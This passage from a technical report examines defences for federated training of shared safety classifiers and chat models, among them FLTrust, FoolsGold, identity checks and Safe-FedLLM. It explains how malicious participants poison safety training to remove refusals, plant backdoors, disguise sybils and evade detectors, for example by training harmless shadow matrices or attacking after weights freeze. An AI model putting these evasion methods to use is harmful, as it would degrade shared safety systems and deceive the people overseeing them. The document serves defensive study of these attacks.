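3. It replaces negative cosines with zero. The result is the trust score, sᵢ.
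4. It stretches or shrinks every update to the length of Δ₀, so that nobody gains from sending a large one.
5. It averages the results, weighted by trust score:

Δ = (s₁·Δ₁·‖Δ₀‖/‖Δ₁‖ + … + sₘ·Δₘ·‖Δ₀‖/‖Δₘ‖) / (s₁ + … + sₘ)

The coordinator uses its own update only to score the others. When Cao and colleagues also included it in the average, an attack designed for FLTrust raised the error on handwritten digits from 7% to 94%. Keeping the negative cosines had a similar effect.

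In FLTrust's main tests, 20% of participants were malicious. Under general attacks, its error was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without attackers, and a backdoor with scaled-up updates succeeded at most 3% of the time. The coordinator still needed the participants' contributions, since training a digit classifier on the 100 root examples alone gave 21% error, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

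Cao and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. These attackers knew everyone's updates, including the coordinator's, and optimized their own against FLTrust's formula to raise the overall error. The backdoor attack wasn't adapted in this way, and it relied on large updates, which step 4 neutralizes. The tests therefore provide much less evidence about how FLTrust would handle a patient attacker with a backdoor.

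Suppose a classifier has three parameters. The first two concern known kinds of abuse, and the third matters only for a new trick missing from the root dataset. The coordinator's update is (3, 4, 0).

| Participant's update | Cosine | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0), known abuse only | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 5), the new trick only | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 5), the new trick, with some disagreement about known abuse | −0.12 | 0 |
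| (3, 4, 5), known abuse and the new trick | 0.71 | 0.71 |

FLTrust gives no weight to an honest company whose update contains only the new discovery, but some weight to one that mixes the discovery with ordinary training. If nine members of a pool send (3, 4, 0) and the tenth sends (3, 4, 5), the tenth update gets a weight of 0.71 and the third parameter rises by 0.26, compared with 0.5 under plain averaging and nothing under the median. FLTrust can therefore retain more rare knowledge than the median does. But the third parameter could instead carry a backdoor, and an attacker who sent (3, 4, 5) would get the same weight.

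The root dataset also has to be reasonably balanced. In a test with no attackers, using photographs from ten classes, the error rate was 18% with a representative root dataset, 21% when 60% of the root examples came from one class, and 90%, no better than guessing, when 80% did. A set of well-known jailbreaks that the coordinator's staff had at hand might be badly skewed in this way.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that any number of attackers can do. The proof assumes that everyone's data, including the root dataset, come from the same distribution, so it does not cover a member that has seen something new. The limit grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the limit is unlikely to be useful in practice for a neural network.

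### One root dataset per group

If a single root dataset can't represent every participant, the coordinator could keep several. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) sorts participants into groups with similar data, gives each group its own root dataset and runs FLTrust within each group. It then combines the groups' results, using a plain average in the basic version. In a safety pool, the groups might be banks, coding tools and children's services.

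In tests with ten groups of ten participants and 20% of participants malicious, FoggyTrust improved on FLTrust most with photographs. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 48.4% under an attack designed to defeat Krum, and from 32.6% to 51.7% under one designed to defeat the trimmed mean. When attackers flipped labels instead, FoggyTrust was slightly less accurate than FLTrust (50.0% against 52.8%). None of the attacks was designed to defeat FoggyTrust itself.

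These figures also cast some doubt on FLTrust. Cao and colleagues reported 82% accuracy on the same photographs under the attack on Krum, but Rassou and Gonzalez, who started from the official code, got 32.1%. They suspect that an undisclosed starting model or some preparation of the images explains the gap.

They also tested the methods on wildlife photographs from three African reserves, with one group per reserve. Here plain averaging was the most accurate method both with and without attackers. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, and FoggyTrust's from 64.6% to 60.3%. Training lasted only 200 rounds, but the data varied naturally, as real logs would.

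Grouping needs more trusted data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided one root dataset of 100 digits among the ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without attackers dropped from 96.3% to 78.8%. Groups would also be small, with three or four members each if ten companies formed three groups. FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores, so if only one member of a group had a score above zero, that member would determine the group's entire result.

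### Learning what normal looks like

GShield needs no root dataset. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the coordinator learn the normal range of updates during some opening rounds, which they assume are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the coordinator compares the participants' changes to the model's last layer, splits the participants into two clusters by similarity, and takes the larger, denser cluster as honest. It records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster. After the opening rounds, it accepts an update only if

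|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ a fixed threshold

The tests had 50 participants, half of whom took part in each round. Attackers relabelled one class as another. The table shows how much of the targeted class the model still recognized after five opening rounds when 25% of participants were malicious.

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
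| Network intrusions | 54.0% | 53.0% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| Images of clothing | 80.5% | 88.8% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 86.8% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

GShield clearly beat these rules, but the comparison leaves out plain averaging, which can do better than the median when attackers only flip labels. More opening rounds didn't always help GShield, whose figure for darknet traffic was 62.3% with 15 opening rounds.

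The attackers didn't know about the defence, and they began only after the opening rounds. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave adaptive attackers, colluding attackers and backdoors to future work. A malicious company would probably be a member from the first day. It could send unusual updates during the opening rounds to widen the normal range, or behave well and later stay just inside it. The fixed range is also a problem for honest members, because their updates should change when users invent a new kind of attack.

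### Careless, dissenting and idle participants

Most bad updates in a real pool will probably come from members who don't mean to harm it. How such an update should affect a member's score depends on what is wrong with the update.

Random labelling errors do surprisingly little damage. If a company gets 10% of its labels wrong at random, the wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones early in training, so its update points the right way on average but is about 80% as long as with clean labels. Each example is then worth roughly 0.8², or 64%, of a clean one. With 20% errors, it is worth 36%, so a company with 100,000 examples adds about as much as 36,000 clean ones would. That is still more than a careful company with 10,000 examples adds, so it makes sense to reduce the error-prone company's weight somewhat, but not to exclude it.

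Consistent errors are worse, because a company whose labellers always mark one kind of fraud as harmless sends the same update as an attacker who flips those labels on purpose. No score computed from updates can distinguish them. The company's response to a complaint is better evidence, since a careless company will usually correct its labels and a hostile one may only pretend to. The coordinator is therefore better off treating a low score as a reason to telephone the company than as proof that the company is hostile.

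Researchers sometimes treat narrow data as low quality too. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022), a review, describes an experiment in which the "bad" participants included 8% who had data for only a few classes and 2% who had wrong labels. A specialist company would fall into the first group, even though its data may be the reason for having a pool.

The same concern applies to the honest updates that filters reject. In tests by Bouchiha and Blanc, Multi-Krum rejected 35% of updates even with no attackers, because they had set it to keep 13 out of 20. Such rejections do little harm if they are spread across all participants, but if they always fall on the same unusual company, its reputation sinks towards zero. An average rejection rate won't reveal this.

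When companies disagree about what counts as harmful, there may be no error to correct. A reputation score based on agreement favours the majority's policy, and one based on a root dataset favours the policy of whoever labelled the data. Giving dissenting companies less weight settles the dispute without discussion. The companies would do better to agree on labels for the disputed categories or leave those categories out of the shared classifier.

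Free riders want the classifier but don't want to contribute. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020) treats them as a type of attacker and notes that they typically upload random updates. These are easy to spot in a large model. With a million parameters, the cosine similarity between a random update and the coordinator's own typically has a magnitude of around 0.001, and it is negative half the time. A cleverer free rider could subtract the previous shared model from the current one and send back the difference. This would look like a normal update and might slightly improve the model, since the next step of training often resembles the last. Giving a free rider's updates a low weight doesn't punish a company that only wants the finished classifier, so the coordinator would have to withhold the classifier itself.

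### Attacks on the score

The best-known attack on a reputation system is to behave well first. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an on-off version in which the attacker builds up trust, flips labels for a while, and then behaves well until its score recovers. If it attacks in a share b of all rounds, its score averages about 1 − b, so its harmful influence per round is about b(1 − b). This is greatest when it attacks half the time, which gives it a quarter of the influence of an attacker at full weight, indefinitely. The value of g makes little difference to this average. Rahmati and Rahmati (2026) designed a reputation system for infrastructure operators that share threat data. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, they also warn that alternating attackers may evade scores based on past behaviour.

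An attacker loses little by waiting. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model can recover from poisoning early in training and that late poisoning does the most damage. A patient attacker's reputation is also highest late in training.

Some designs try to remove the advantage an attacker gains from a good record. Bouchiha and Blanc make reputation fall faster after a poor training task than it rises after a good one. *Secure-CHG* (2026) and *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) both combine a participant's long-term score with a score for its current update. If the coordinator multiplies the two, a recognizably bad update would immediately lose its weight, whatever its sender's record. So would an honest company's update if it contained a surprising discovery.

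A few studies have measured such attacks. Bouchiha and Blanc started a backdoor attack at round 0, 30 or 60 of training on images of clothing. Starting later did not help the attackers. The filters still caught 98% to 99% of malicious updates, and the backdoor worked about 10% of the time, which is chance level. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) tested attackers who switched at random between honest and malicious roles, and reports that its defence improved accuracy under every pattern tried. Both results are encouraging, but they concern attacks that the defence could recognize once they began, and an attacker whose malicious updates the coordinator can't recognize has no need to alternate.

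An attacker with a ruined score can also leave and come back under a new name. If newcomers start at 0.5, the neutral value Bouchiha and Blanc use, then with g = 0.95 an attacker gains by re-registering after 14 bad rounds. By repeating this, the attacker can keep its weight from falling much below half. Starting newcomers at zero removes the incentive, but honest new members would then begin with no weight and need 14 good rounds to reach half. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that participants might put up collateral, though they didn't test re-entry. Companies can't change their names as easily as phone owners can, but a coordinator should still carry over a member's record when the member is sold, renamed or replaced by a subsidiary.

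Where participants rate one another, they can lie. The review of incentive systems covers studies in which simulated attackers gave their accomplices perfect ratings. Using the median rating instead of the mean limits the effect. In a pool of ten, if eight honest members rate an attacker at 0.1 and its one accomplice rates it at 1, the mean is 0.2 but the median is 0.1. Competing companies would also have a motive to underrate each other.

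A coordinator can compute the scores itself, without explicit ratings. But if the scores are based on agreement, accomplices can still raise each other's scores by sending nearly identical updates, just as they can to get past Krum.

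## What if one attacker controls several participants?

A single attacker can create several identities, called *sybils*, and pose as separate participants. With enough of them, the attacker can defeat any rule that relies on honest participants being in the majority. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that large networks of strangers can't keep sybils out in practice unless a trusted authority checks identities.

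### How many identities an attacker needs

Suppose a pool has ten honest organizations and accepts anyone who registers. If an attacker registers eleven false ones, there are 21 values for each parameter, and the median is the eleventh in order. The attacker places all eleven of its values below the honest ones, so the median is its own number, which it can choose freely. Even ten false members are enough if the coordinator averages the two middle values, because one of them is then the attacker's.

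The trimmed mean fails sooner if the coordinator has underestimated the number of attackers. Suppose the coordinator drops the two highest and two lowest values, and five false members join. All ten honest organizations propose raising a parameter by 1, and the five false ones send −10. Trimming removes two of the −10s and two of the 1s. The remaining three −10s and eight 1s average −2.

An attacker who wants only one kind of mistake may need far fewer identities. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest participants images of a different handwritten digit and combined their updates by plain averaging. They then added false participants that labelled ones as sevens. One false participant made the model read 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two raised this to 96.2%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.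 Two were enough because only one honest participant had any ones. Similarly, if a single bank holds nearly all of a pool's examples of some type of fraud, two false banks could outweigh it on that type without the other members noticing.

The published version of this work, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, found that the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum also failed as the number of sybils rose towards nine. It also describes another attack, which needlessly prolongs training. Coordinators often stop training once the model stops improving. Five sybils among fifteen participants kept disturbing the model so that it never met this condition, and training continued for as long as the attacker wanted.

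### Checking identities without an authority

Without an authority, a coordinator can either test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted. Douceur showed that both methods have serious limits.

A direct test of whether two participants are separate has to be a task that one party couldn't do for both at once, such as solving a hard puzzle in a limited time. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the coordinator tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machines to pass as any number of participants.

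Vouching has a similar weakness. If a pool admits any company that two existing members recommend, an attacker who controls two members can add as many fake companies as they like. Requiring more recommendations helps only while the attacker controls fewer members than the number required.

Douceur also warns that many systems rely on an authority without their designers realizing it. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses. A pool that recognizes its members by their email domains would similarly depend on domain registrars.

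These results apply to parties that start out as strangers on a large network, but ten companies can meet in person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that an authority usually has to check by hand that each party has only one identity, which is expensive on a large scale, and that it must also revoke lost or stolen identities. An authority for a pool of ten companies can easily do both.

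### FoolsGold

If a coordinator can't check identities, it can look for participants that behave too much alike. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold on the assumption that sybils share a goal and therefore send more similar updates than honest participants do. Each round works like this:

1. The coordinator adds up all the updates each participant has sent so far. Single updates vary by chance, and the sum shows more clearly where a participant is pushing the model.
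2. It computes the cosine between every two sums, and notes each participant's highest similarity to anyone else.
3. It reduces the similarity counted against a participant if the other one has an even closer match elsewhere. This protects an honest participant that happens to resemble a group of sybils.
4. It gives each participant a weight, α, of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and scales all the weights so that the largest is 1.
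5. It replaces each α with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cutting off the result at 0 and 1. In effect, any α below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any α above about 0.62 becomes 1.
6. It multiplies each update by its weight and adds the results to the model.

Unlike the trimmed mean, FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. In one test, Fung and colleagues added 990 sybils to ten honest participants, and FoolsGold still prevented the attack. It did worst against an attacker controlling only one participant, because it detects sybils by the similarity of their contributions. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

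FoolsGold can also penalize honest organizations with similar data. Suppose a pool has two banks whose customers face the same frauds, so their summed updates have a similarity of 0.8, while no other similarity in the pool exceeds 0.2. The other eight members start with α = 0.8 and the banks with 0.2. Scaling raises the banks to 0.25, which step 5 turns into zero. The classifier then learns nothing from the two members that know most about fraud. In this pool, the banks would begin to lose weight at a similarity of about 0.5 and lose all of it by 0.7. If all ten members were equally alike, scaling would restore everyone to full weight, so the rule most penalizes pairs of similar companies in an otherwise varied pool.

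Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on participants with overlapping data, and the attack succeeded at most about 1% of the time. But a low success rate doesn't show that honest participants kept their weight. In a test on network intrusion data with a single attacker, FoolsGold wrongly treated an honest participant as working with the attacker, and the model became worse at identifying that participant's category.

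An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make their sybils look different. Suppose the attacker wants to push the model by (1, 0) twice. One sybil sends (1, 3) and the other sends (1, −3). The cosine similarity of these updates is −0.8, so they look very different, but they add up to (2, 0), the full attack. This worked on handwritten digits when FoolsGold compared all the parameters. It failed when FoolsGold compared only the most influential 10% or fewer, because the attacker had hidden the differences in parameters that hardly affected the model. When FoolsGold compared only 1% of the parameters, accuracy began to fall because honest participants also started to look alike.

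Sybils can also take turns, sending poisoned contributions only while their histories look different enough from one another. At the strictest setting that Fung and colleagues discuss, this required at least ten sybils for each honest participant with opposing data. That requirement is a substantial obstacle if every identity costs money, but not if registration is free.

A later defence, *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), discards any update that is an exact weighted sum of others, instead of discarding similar updates. The paper reports few successful attacks with 20% to 80% of participants malicious, in tests that included images and news articles, though accuracy stayed high only up to 50%. It is hard to see why the method works so well, because in a model with a million parameters, twenty separately trained updates are almost never exact weighted sums of each other, and a little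 added noise would make even copied updates count as independent.

### An identity check for hospitals

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between judging updates and checking identities. The study divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small network to predict which patients died in hospital. From round 10 of 50, either 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils joined, making up 17% to 60% of participants.

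The sybils used three strategies. In the first, they all sent the same large random update. In the second, they added separate noise to each copy of that update. In the third, they trained normally on 5,000 real records with the labels reversed. The table gives the chance that the final model rated a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5. Without an attack, plain averaging scored 0.874.

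| Defence | 5 sybils, reversed labels | 10 sybils, reversed labels | 10 sybils, identical | 10 sybils, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 | below 0.5 | 0.790 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 | below 0.5 | 0.897 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.888 | failed |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Plain averaging without an identity check fell to 0.826 with two identical sybils and to 0.568 with five. Limiting the size of updates worked against ten identical sybils (0.880), whose updates were far larger than the hospitals'. It failed against fifteen (0.435) because the limit was the median update size, and the median update now came from a sybil. It also failed against ten sybils with reversed labels (0.202) because their updates were ordinary in size.

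The median, the trimmed mean and Krum did well while the sybils were a minority, but each failed against at least one attack strategy once sybils made up half the participants. FoolsGold kept its score of 0.888 even with fifteen identical sybils, because it gave them no weight from the first round of the attack.

Adding noise reversed that result. The noise cut the typical similarity between sybils from 1 to 0.5. The hospitals were now more alike than the sybils because their updates all reflected the same medical patterns, so FoolsGold penalized the hospitals. With only five sybils, their share of the total weight rose from a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the model's score fell to 0.464.

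This is damaging evidence against FoolsGold, with two qualifications. First, Tertulino and colleagues left out its optional focus on influential parameters, which Fung and colleagues had added to counter noise. Second, with much less noise, FoolsGold and Krum both scored at least 0.893 against ten sybils, while the median dropped to 0.500. An attacker therefore does best if it knows which rule the coordinator uses.

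The identity check accepts or rejects updates based only on who sent them. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, inspects each hospital's documents and signs a digital credential. In every round, the hospital registers a fingerprint of its update on a shared ledger, which accepts fingerprints only from holders of valid credentials. The coordinator then combines only the updates that match registered fingerprints. In the experiment, the ledger rejected all 15,785 attempts by sybils to register an update. The design guarantees this result if the issuer is honest, nobody breaks the cryptography, and the ledger and coordinator work as intended, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

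The check didn't stop licensed hospitals from poisoning the model. Averaging scored 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its labels and 0.411 when the two largest did. Taking the median of the admitted updates instead raised the scores to 0.894 and 0.893. The median also scored 0.893 with the check in place and 5, 10 or 15 sybils trying to join. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend using both the check and the median. The dishonest hospitals in their tests tried only to lower overall accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors, which the median can fail to stop.

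A pool of companies probably doesn't need the ledger, because a coordinator could exclude sybils just as well by issuing ordinary digital certificates. The ledger lets members verify who took part without trusting the coordinator's logs, but one round with ten participants would cost about $28 on the main Ethereum network, or about $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

### Subsidiaries, shell companies and stolen credentials

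Hospitals are a favourable case because governments already license them. AI companies have no equivalent licence, and registering a company is cheap. A check that requires only incorporation papers would admit a shell company with no customers and no data of its own. As Tertulino and colleagues note, a false identity costs as much as deceiving or corrupting its issuer. Here, that might mean paying for a filing fee and a convincing website.

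Subsidiaries are harder to screen out than fake participants because they are real organizations. Suppose a corporate group joins a ten-member pool through its cloud business, its search business and a start-up it bought last year. All three may have genuine users and separate data, and all three would pass an identity check, but one head office can direct their three votes. With one ally, it would have four, the most that the median can tolerate in a pool of ten. The coordinator therefore needs to know who controls each member, and to check again after mergers. It could still accept separate updates from the three businesses but give them one shared vote.

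An attacker can also acquire identities by breaking into members' systems. A stolen credential is genuine, so the check accepts it until somebody notices the theft and revokes the credential. In the hospital system, revocation blocks later submissions but doesn't undo earlier ones, so the coordinator would need old versions of the classifier to restore.

### When honest companies fail together

Real, independent companies can also make the same mistake without anyone controlling them. Six of ten members might buy their labels from the same supplier. If the supplier's instructions wrongly treat one kind of investment scam as ordinary advertising, all six will push the classifier in the same wrong direction. The median will then fall among their contributions, even though the other four members have correct labels. An identity check can't help, because every member is who it says it is.

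FoolsGold might reduce the six companies' weight because their updates are alike. But it might do the same if the supplier's labels were right and the other four companies were wrong. Similar updates suggest a common cause, which can be an attacker, a shared mistake or correct labels.

The training of FGLGuard, the safety classifier for multi-agent systems, illustrates this dependence. Yu and colleagues used one language model to label all the Agent-SafetyBench tasks for every simulated operator. When they had GPT-5 relabel samples, its agreement with the original labels was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The safety systems still ranked in the same order under GPT-5's labels. But operators that share a labelling model also share its mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same model won't reveal them.

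Shared suppliers also make simultaneous breaches much more likely. In the earlier example, twelve companies each have a 1% chance per year of a breach that corrupts their updates. If these risks are independent, the chance that two or more companies are breached in the same year is about 0.6%, and the chance for six or more is about one in a billion. But if six of them run the same training software, and its maker has a 1% chance per year of a breach that corrupts all six, the chance of six or more corrupted members is at least 1%. The median's guarantee no longer holds at that point, because half the pool is corrupted.

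The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how many independent failures a pool can survive. A coordinator can estimate this better by asking members which labelling firms, labelling models and training software they use. It could also send a sample of prompts to a second labelling firm, which would expose the mistaken instructions about scams without anyone having to inspect an update.

### Weights as a target

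How much an extra identity is worth depends on how the coordinator assigns weights. FGLGuard, which gives every domain equal weight, divides each domain's share among its operators in proportion to their data:

weight of an operator = (1 / number of domains) × (its data / all data in its domain)

When four domains are weighted equally, an operator that is alone in its domain has a quarter of the total weight, however many examples it holds. In a pool of ten operators with equal votes, it would have a tenth. It therefore has to scale up a malicious update only four times instead of ten, which makes the update less conspicuous. In Yu and colleagues' test, each domain had two operators, so no operator had a full quarter of the weight.

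Yu and colleagues prove that an operator gains nothing by splitting into two within the same domain, provided that the two halves report the same total data and return the same parameters. This removes one reason for creating sybils. But a false operator can still inflate its reported data count or register under a domain of its own.

Suppose ten honest companies hold 10,000 examples each, spread over four domains, and one false company joins. Its share of the total weight would be:

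| Weighting | What the false company claims | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Nothing | 9.1% |
| By amount of data | 100,000 examples | 50% |
| By domain, then data | 100,000 examples, in a domain with three honest companies | 19.2% |
| By domain, then data | A fifth domain of its own | 20% |

Dividing weight by domain limits the benefit of inflated data counts, but anyone who persuades the coordinator to recognize a new domain gains weight. Four false companies with four new domains would have half the total weight. A coordinator can prevent this by setting the list of domains itself and asking for evidence before adding one.

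A real domain with only one operator is harder to protect. The coordinator could take the median within each domain, but that requires at least three operators to withstand a bad one. With a single operator, the median is whatever that operator sends. Taking the median across domains instead would restrain a bad operator, but it would also discard most of what an honest specialist knows. The safest remedy is probably to recruit other operators in that domain, if any exist, and to limit the lone operator's weight until they join.

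## Have these defences worked on language-model safety training?

The older aggregation rules have mostly failed. In tests on chat models that several participants trained together, a few malicious participants removed much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FoolsGold usually restored only a small part of it. Safety training after aggregation and a detector trained on known harmful updates both worked much better, but neither was tested against an attacker who had prepared for it. Nearly all of these models write answers instead of labelling prompts, so the results apply only partly to a safety classifier.

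### Participants who train on harmful answers

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) simulated ten participants fine-tuning a chat model on requests paired with answers. Seven honest participants used real conversations, in which the model helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Three malicious participants followed the prescribed training but used harmful requests paired with answers that comply. This attack, called data poisoning, didn't require them to tamper with an update.

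Participants shared only LoRA (low-rank adaptation) updates. LoRA reduces the compute needed to fine-tune a large model by leaving the original parameters fixed and training small added matrices, so participants need to send only those matrices. Each participant had 500 examples. Training ran for 100 rounds, each with three participants drawn at random. The starting model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, had no safety training, so it could learn to refuse only from the participants' data.

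Ye and colleagues then gave the model harmful requests from a standard test set. They measured the share of safe responses with a simple search for set phrases and, separately, with MD-Judge, a language model that classifies a request and its answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives both scores for two combinations of data. In the first, honest participants used LMSYS-Chat conversations and attackers used the public BeaverTails dataset. In the second, honest participants used WildChat conversations and attackers used answers written by a language model. The DnC rule removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation.

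| Rule | First pair: phrases | First pair: judge | Second pair: phrases | Second pair: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 43.3% |
| Plain averaging | 49.8% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 40.0% | 10.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.0% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| DnC | 56.0% | 25.4% | 45.6% | 9.0% |
| FoolsGold | 46.9% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

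The attack hardly affected the model's helpfulness score, which was 4.14 in the first pair, compared with 4.19 without an attack. A coordinator that tested only helpfulness would have missed the attack. According to the abstract, existing defences gained at most 4 percentage points. That understates DnC's gain in the second pair, which was 15 points on the phrase search, though only 3 by the judge's scores.

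Ye and colleagues suggest that the attack is hard to detect because harmful and ordinary training both teach the model to answer questions directly and in detail. They checked this with six honest and four malicious participants, whose data came from five sources. The attackers' updates did not form a separate cluster, and Krum gave no weight to two of the honest participants.

### Repair after aggregation

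Since the coordinator couldn't identify the bad updates, Ye and colleagues had it repair the combined model. After the last round, the coordinator fine-tuned the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. These examples came from an existing dataset, from another language model, or from the attacked model itself, which received a reminder to respond safely.

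| Source of the repair examples | First pair: phrases | First pair: judge | Second pair: phrases | Second pair: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 49.8% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Existing dataset | 68.7% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% |
| Another language model | 77.3% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| The attacked model | 62.7% | 72.9% | 58.1% | 62.1% |

When the repair used examples from another model, the judge rated the repaired model safer than the one that had never been attacked. The repair also helped without any attackers, raising the judge's score on WildChat from 43.3% to 74.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from safety training that the participants' own data had lacked. But the repaired model scored 72.5% after an attack, close to the 74.6% without one, so the poison had little measurable effect after the repair.

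Ye and colleagues also tried this repair after six other aggregation rules. The judge's score ranged from 82.3% to 88.1%, compared with 84.2% after plain averaging, so the choice of rule made little difference when the coordinator repaired the model afterwards.

The repair works on harms that the coordinator can list, alone or with a language model's help. The test requests also involved harms of this kind. The repair could leave a backdoor on one obscure subject untouched, as in the earlier example with features A and B, but these experiments didn't include such a backdoor.

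### A detector trained on harmful updates

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, kept the same basic set-up but used newer models and tried to recognize malicious updates directly. Their method works like this:

1. Before joint training begins, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious participants and collects their LoRA updates, which it can label because it knows which is which.
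2. From each update it takes the changes to one set of LoRA matrices in the model's first layer, and scales them to a total length of 1. Only the direction of the change then matters. Call the result x.
3. It trains a logistic regression on these examples. The probability that an update is malicious is s = 1/(1 + e^−(a·x + c)), where training sets the weights a and the constant c.
4. During joint training, it converts the probabilities into a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each participant, and multiplies this by the participant's amount of data when averaging.
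5. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, it discards the whole round.

The method has three versions, which produce the weight differently. *Step-Level* checks the update after each of the participant's ten training steps and keeps a decaying score like those of the reputation systems described earlier. *Client-Level* checks only the finished update and averages the results over past rounds. Both stop revising their weights after round 20, because the detector becomes less accurate as the shared model changes.

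*Shadow-Level* avoids this problem by having each participant train a second, "shadow" set of LoRA matrices, which are used only for detection and never enter the shared model. If the detector flags a share ρ of the shadow training steps, the participant's weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. One flagged step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and five in ten cut it to 0.008.

The table gives results when three of the ten participants are malicious, again with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. Llama is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen is Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

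| Rule | Llama: phrases | Llama: judge | Qwen: phrases | Qwen: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 90.8% | 75.8% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| Plain averaging | 51.7% | 14.8% | 60.8% | 44.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 11.4% | 60.4% | 43.5% |
| FoolsGold | 53.3% | 18.1% | 72.1% | 61.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 20.6% | 72.9% | 59.0% |
| FLAME | 52.5% | 18.5% | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| DnC | 60.0% | 16.9% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
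| Step-Level | 88.9% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 58.5% |
| Client-Level | 84.4% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Shadow-Level | 91.9% | 77.1% | 97.9% | 96.9% |

Shadow-Level completely restored the safety of both models. In the Llama tests with 30% malicious participants, it caught every malicious update and never flagged an honest one. It still scored 94.0% on the phrase search when half the participants were malicious. Training with plain averaging took 2 hours and 35 minutes. Shadow-Level took only five minutes longer, but its shadow matrices doubled the memory needed.

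The older rules did better on Qwen than on Llama. DnC recovered about half of the safety Qwen had lost and beat both Step-Level and Client-Level. On the other three dataset pairs, all versions of Safe-FedLLM beat every older rule on Qwen.

### What the detector depends on

The detector had an advantage over the older rules because it was trained on labelled examples of the attack. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples, but the harmful data for training the detector and for attacking the model came from the same datasets, so the results don't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of harm. A comparison with another defence that uses labelled safety data, such as the repair by Ye and colleagues, would be fairer, but Tao and colleagues didn't include one.

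The detector also works only if joint training starts from the same random LoRA matrices as the simulations. LoRA represents each change to the model as a product of two matrices, one of which starts out random. The detector examines the other matrix, and the direction training moves it depends on the random one. Tao and colleagues warn that real participants may not all use the same starting point. This seems manageable in a pool of ten companies, because the coordinator can send everyone the matrices it used. Changing to a new base model takes more work, since the coordinator would probably have to train a new detector.

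The most successful version has a more serious weakness because participants run the check themselves. A malicious company could train its shadow matrices on harmless conversations and its real update on harmful ones. The coordinator would find nothing wrong with the shadow matrices and give the real update full weight. Step-Level has a similar problem, because the coordinator must trust participants' reports of their intermediate steps. Only Client-Level checks the update that enters the model, and it had the lowest phrase-search score of the three on both models in the table.

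Client-Level freezes its weights after round 20, so an attacker could train honestly until then and attack at full weight for the remaining 80 rounds. Because each round draws three of the ten participants, the attacker would have to train honestly in about six rounds. An attacker who knew that the detector uses only the first layer could also try to confine the harmful changes to later layers. Tao and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks. Their attackers trained on harmful data from the start and didn't try to hide it.

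### Only three participants per round

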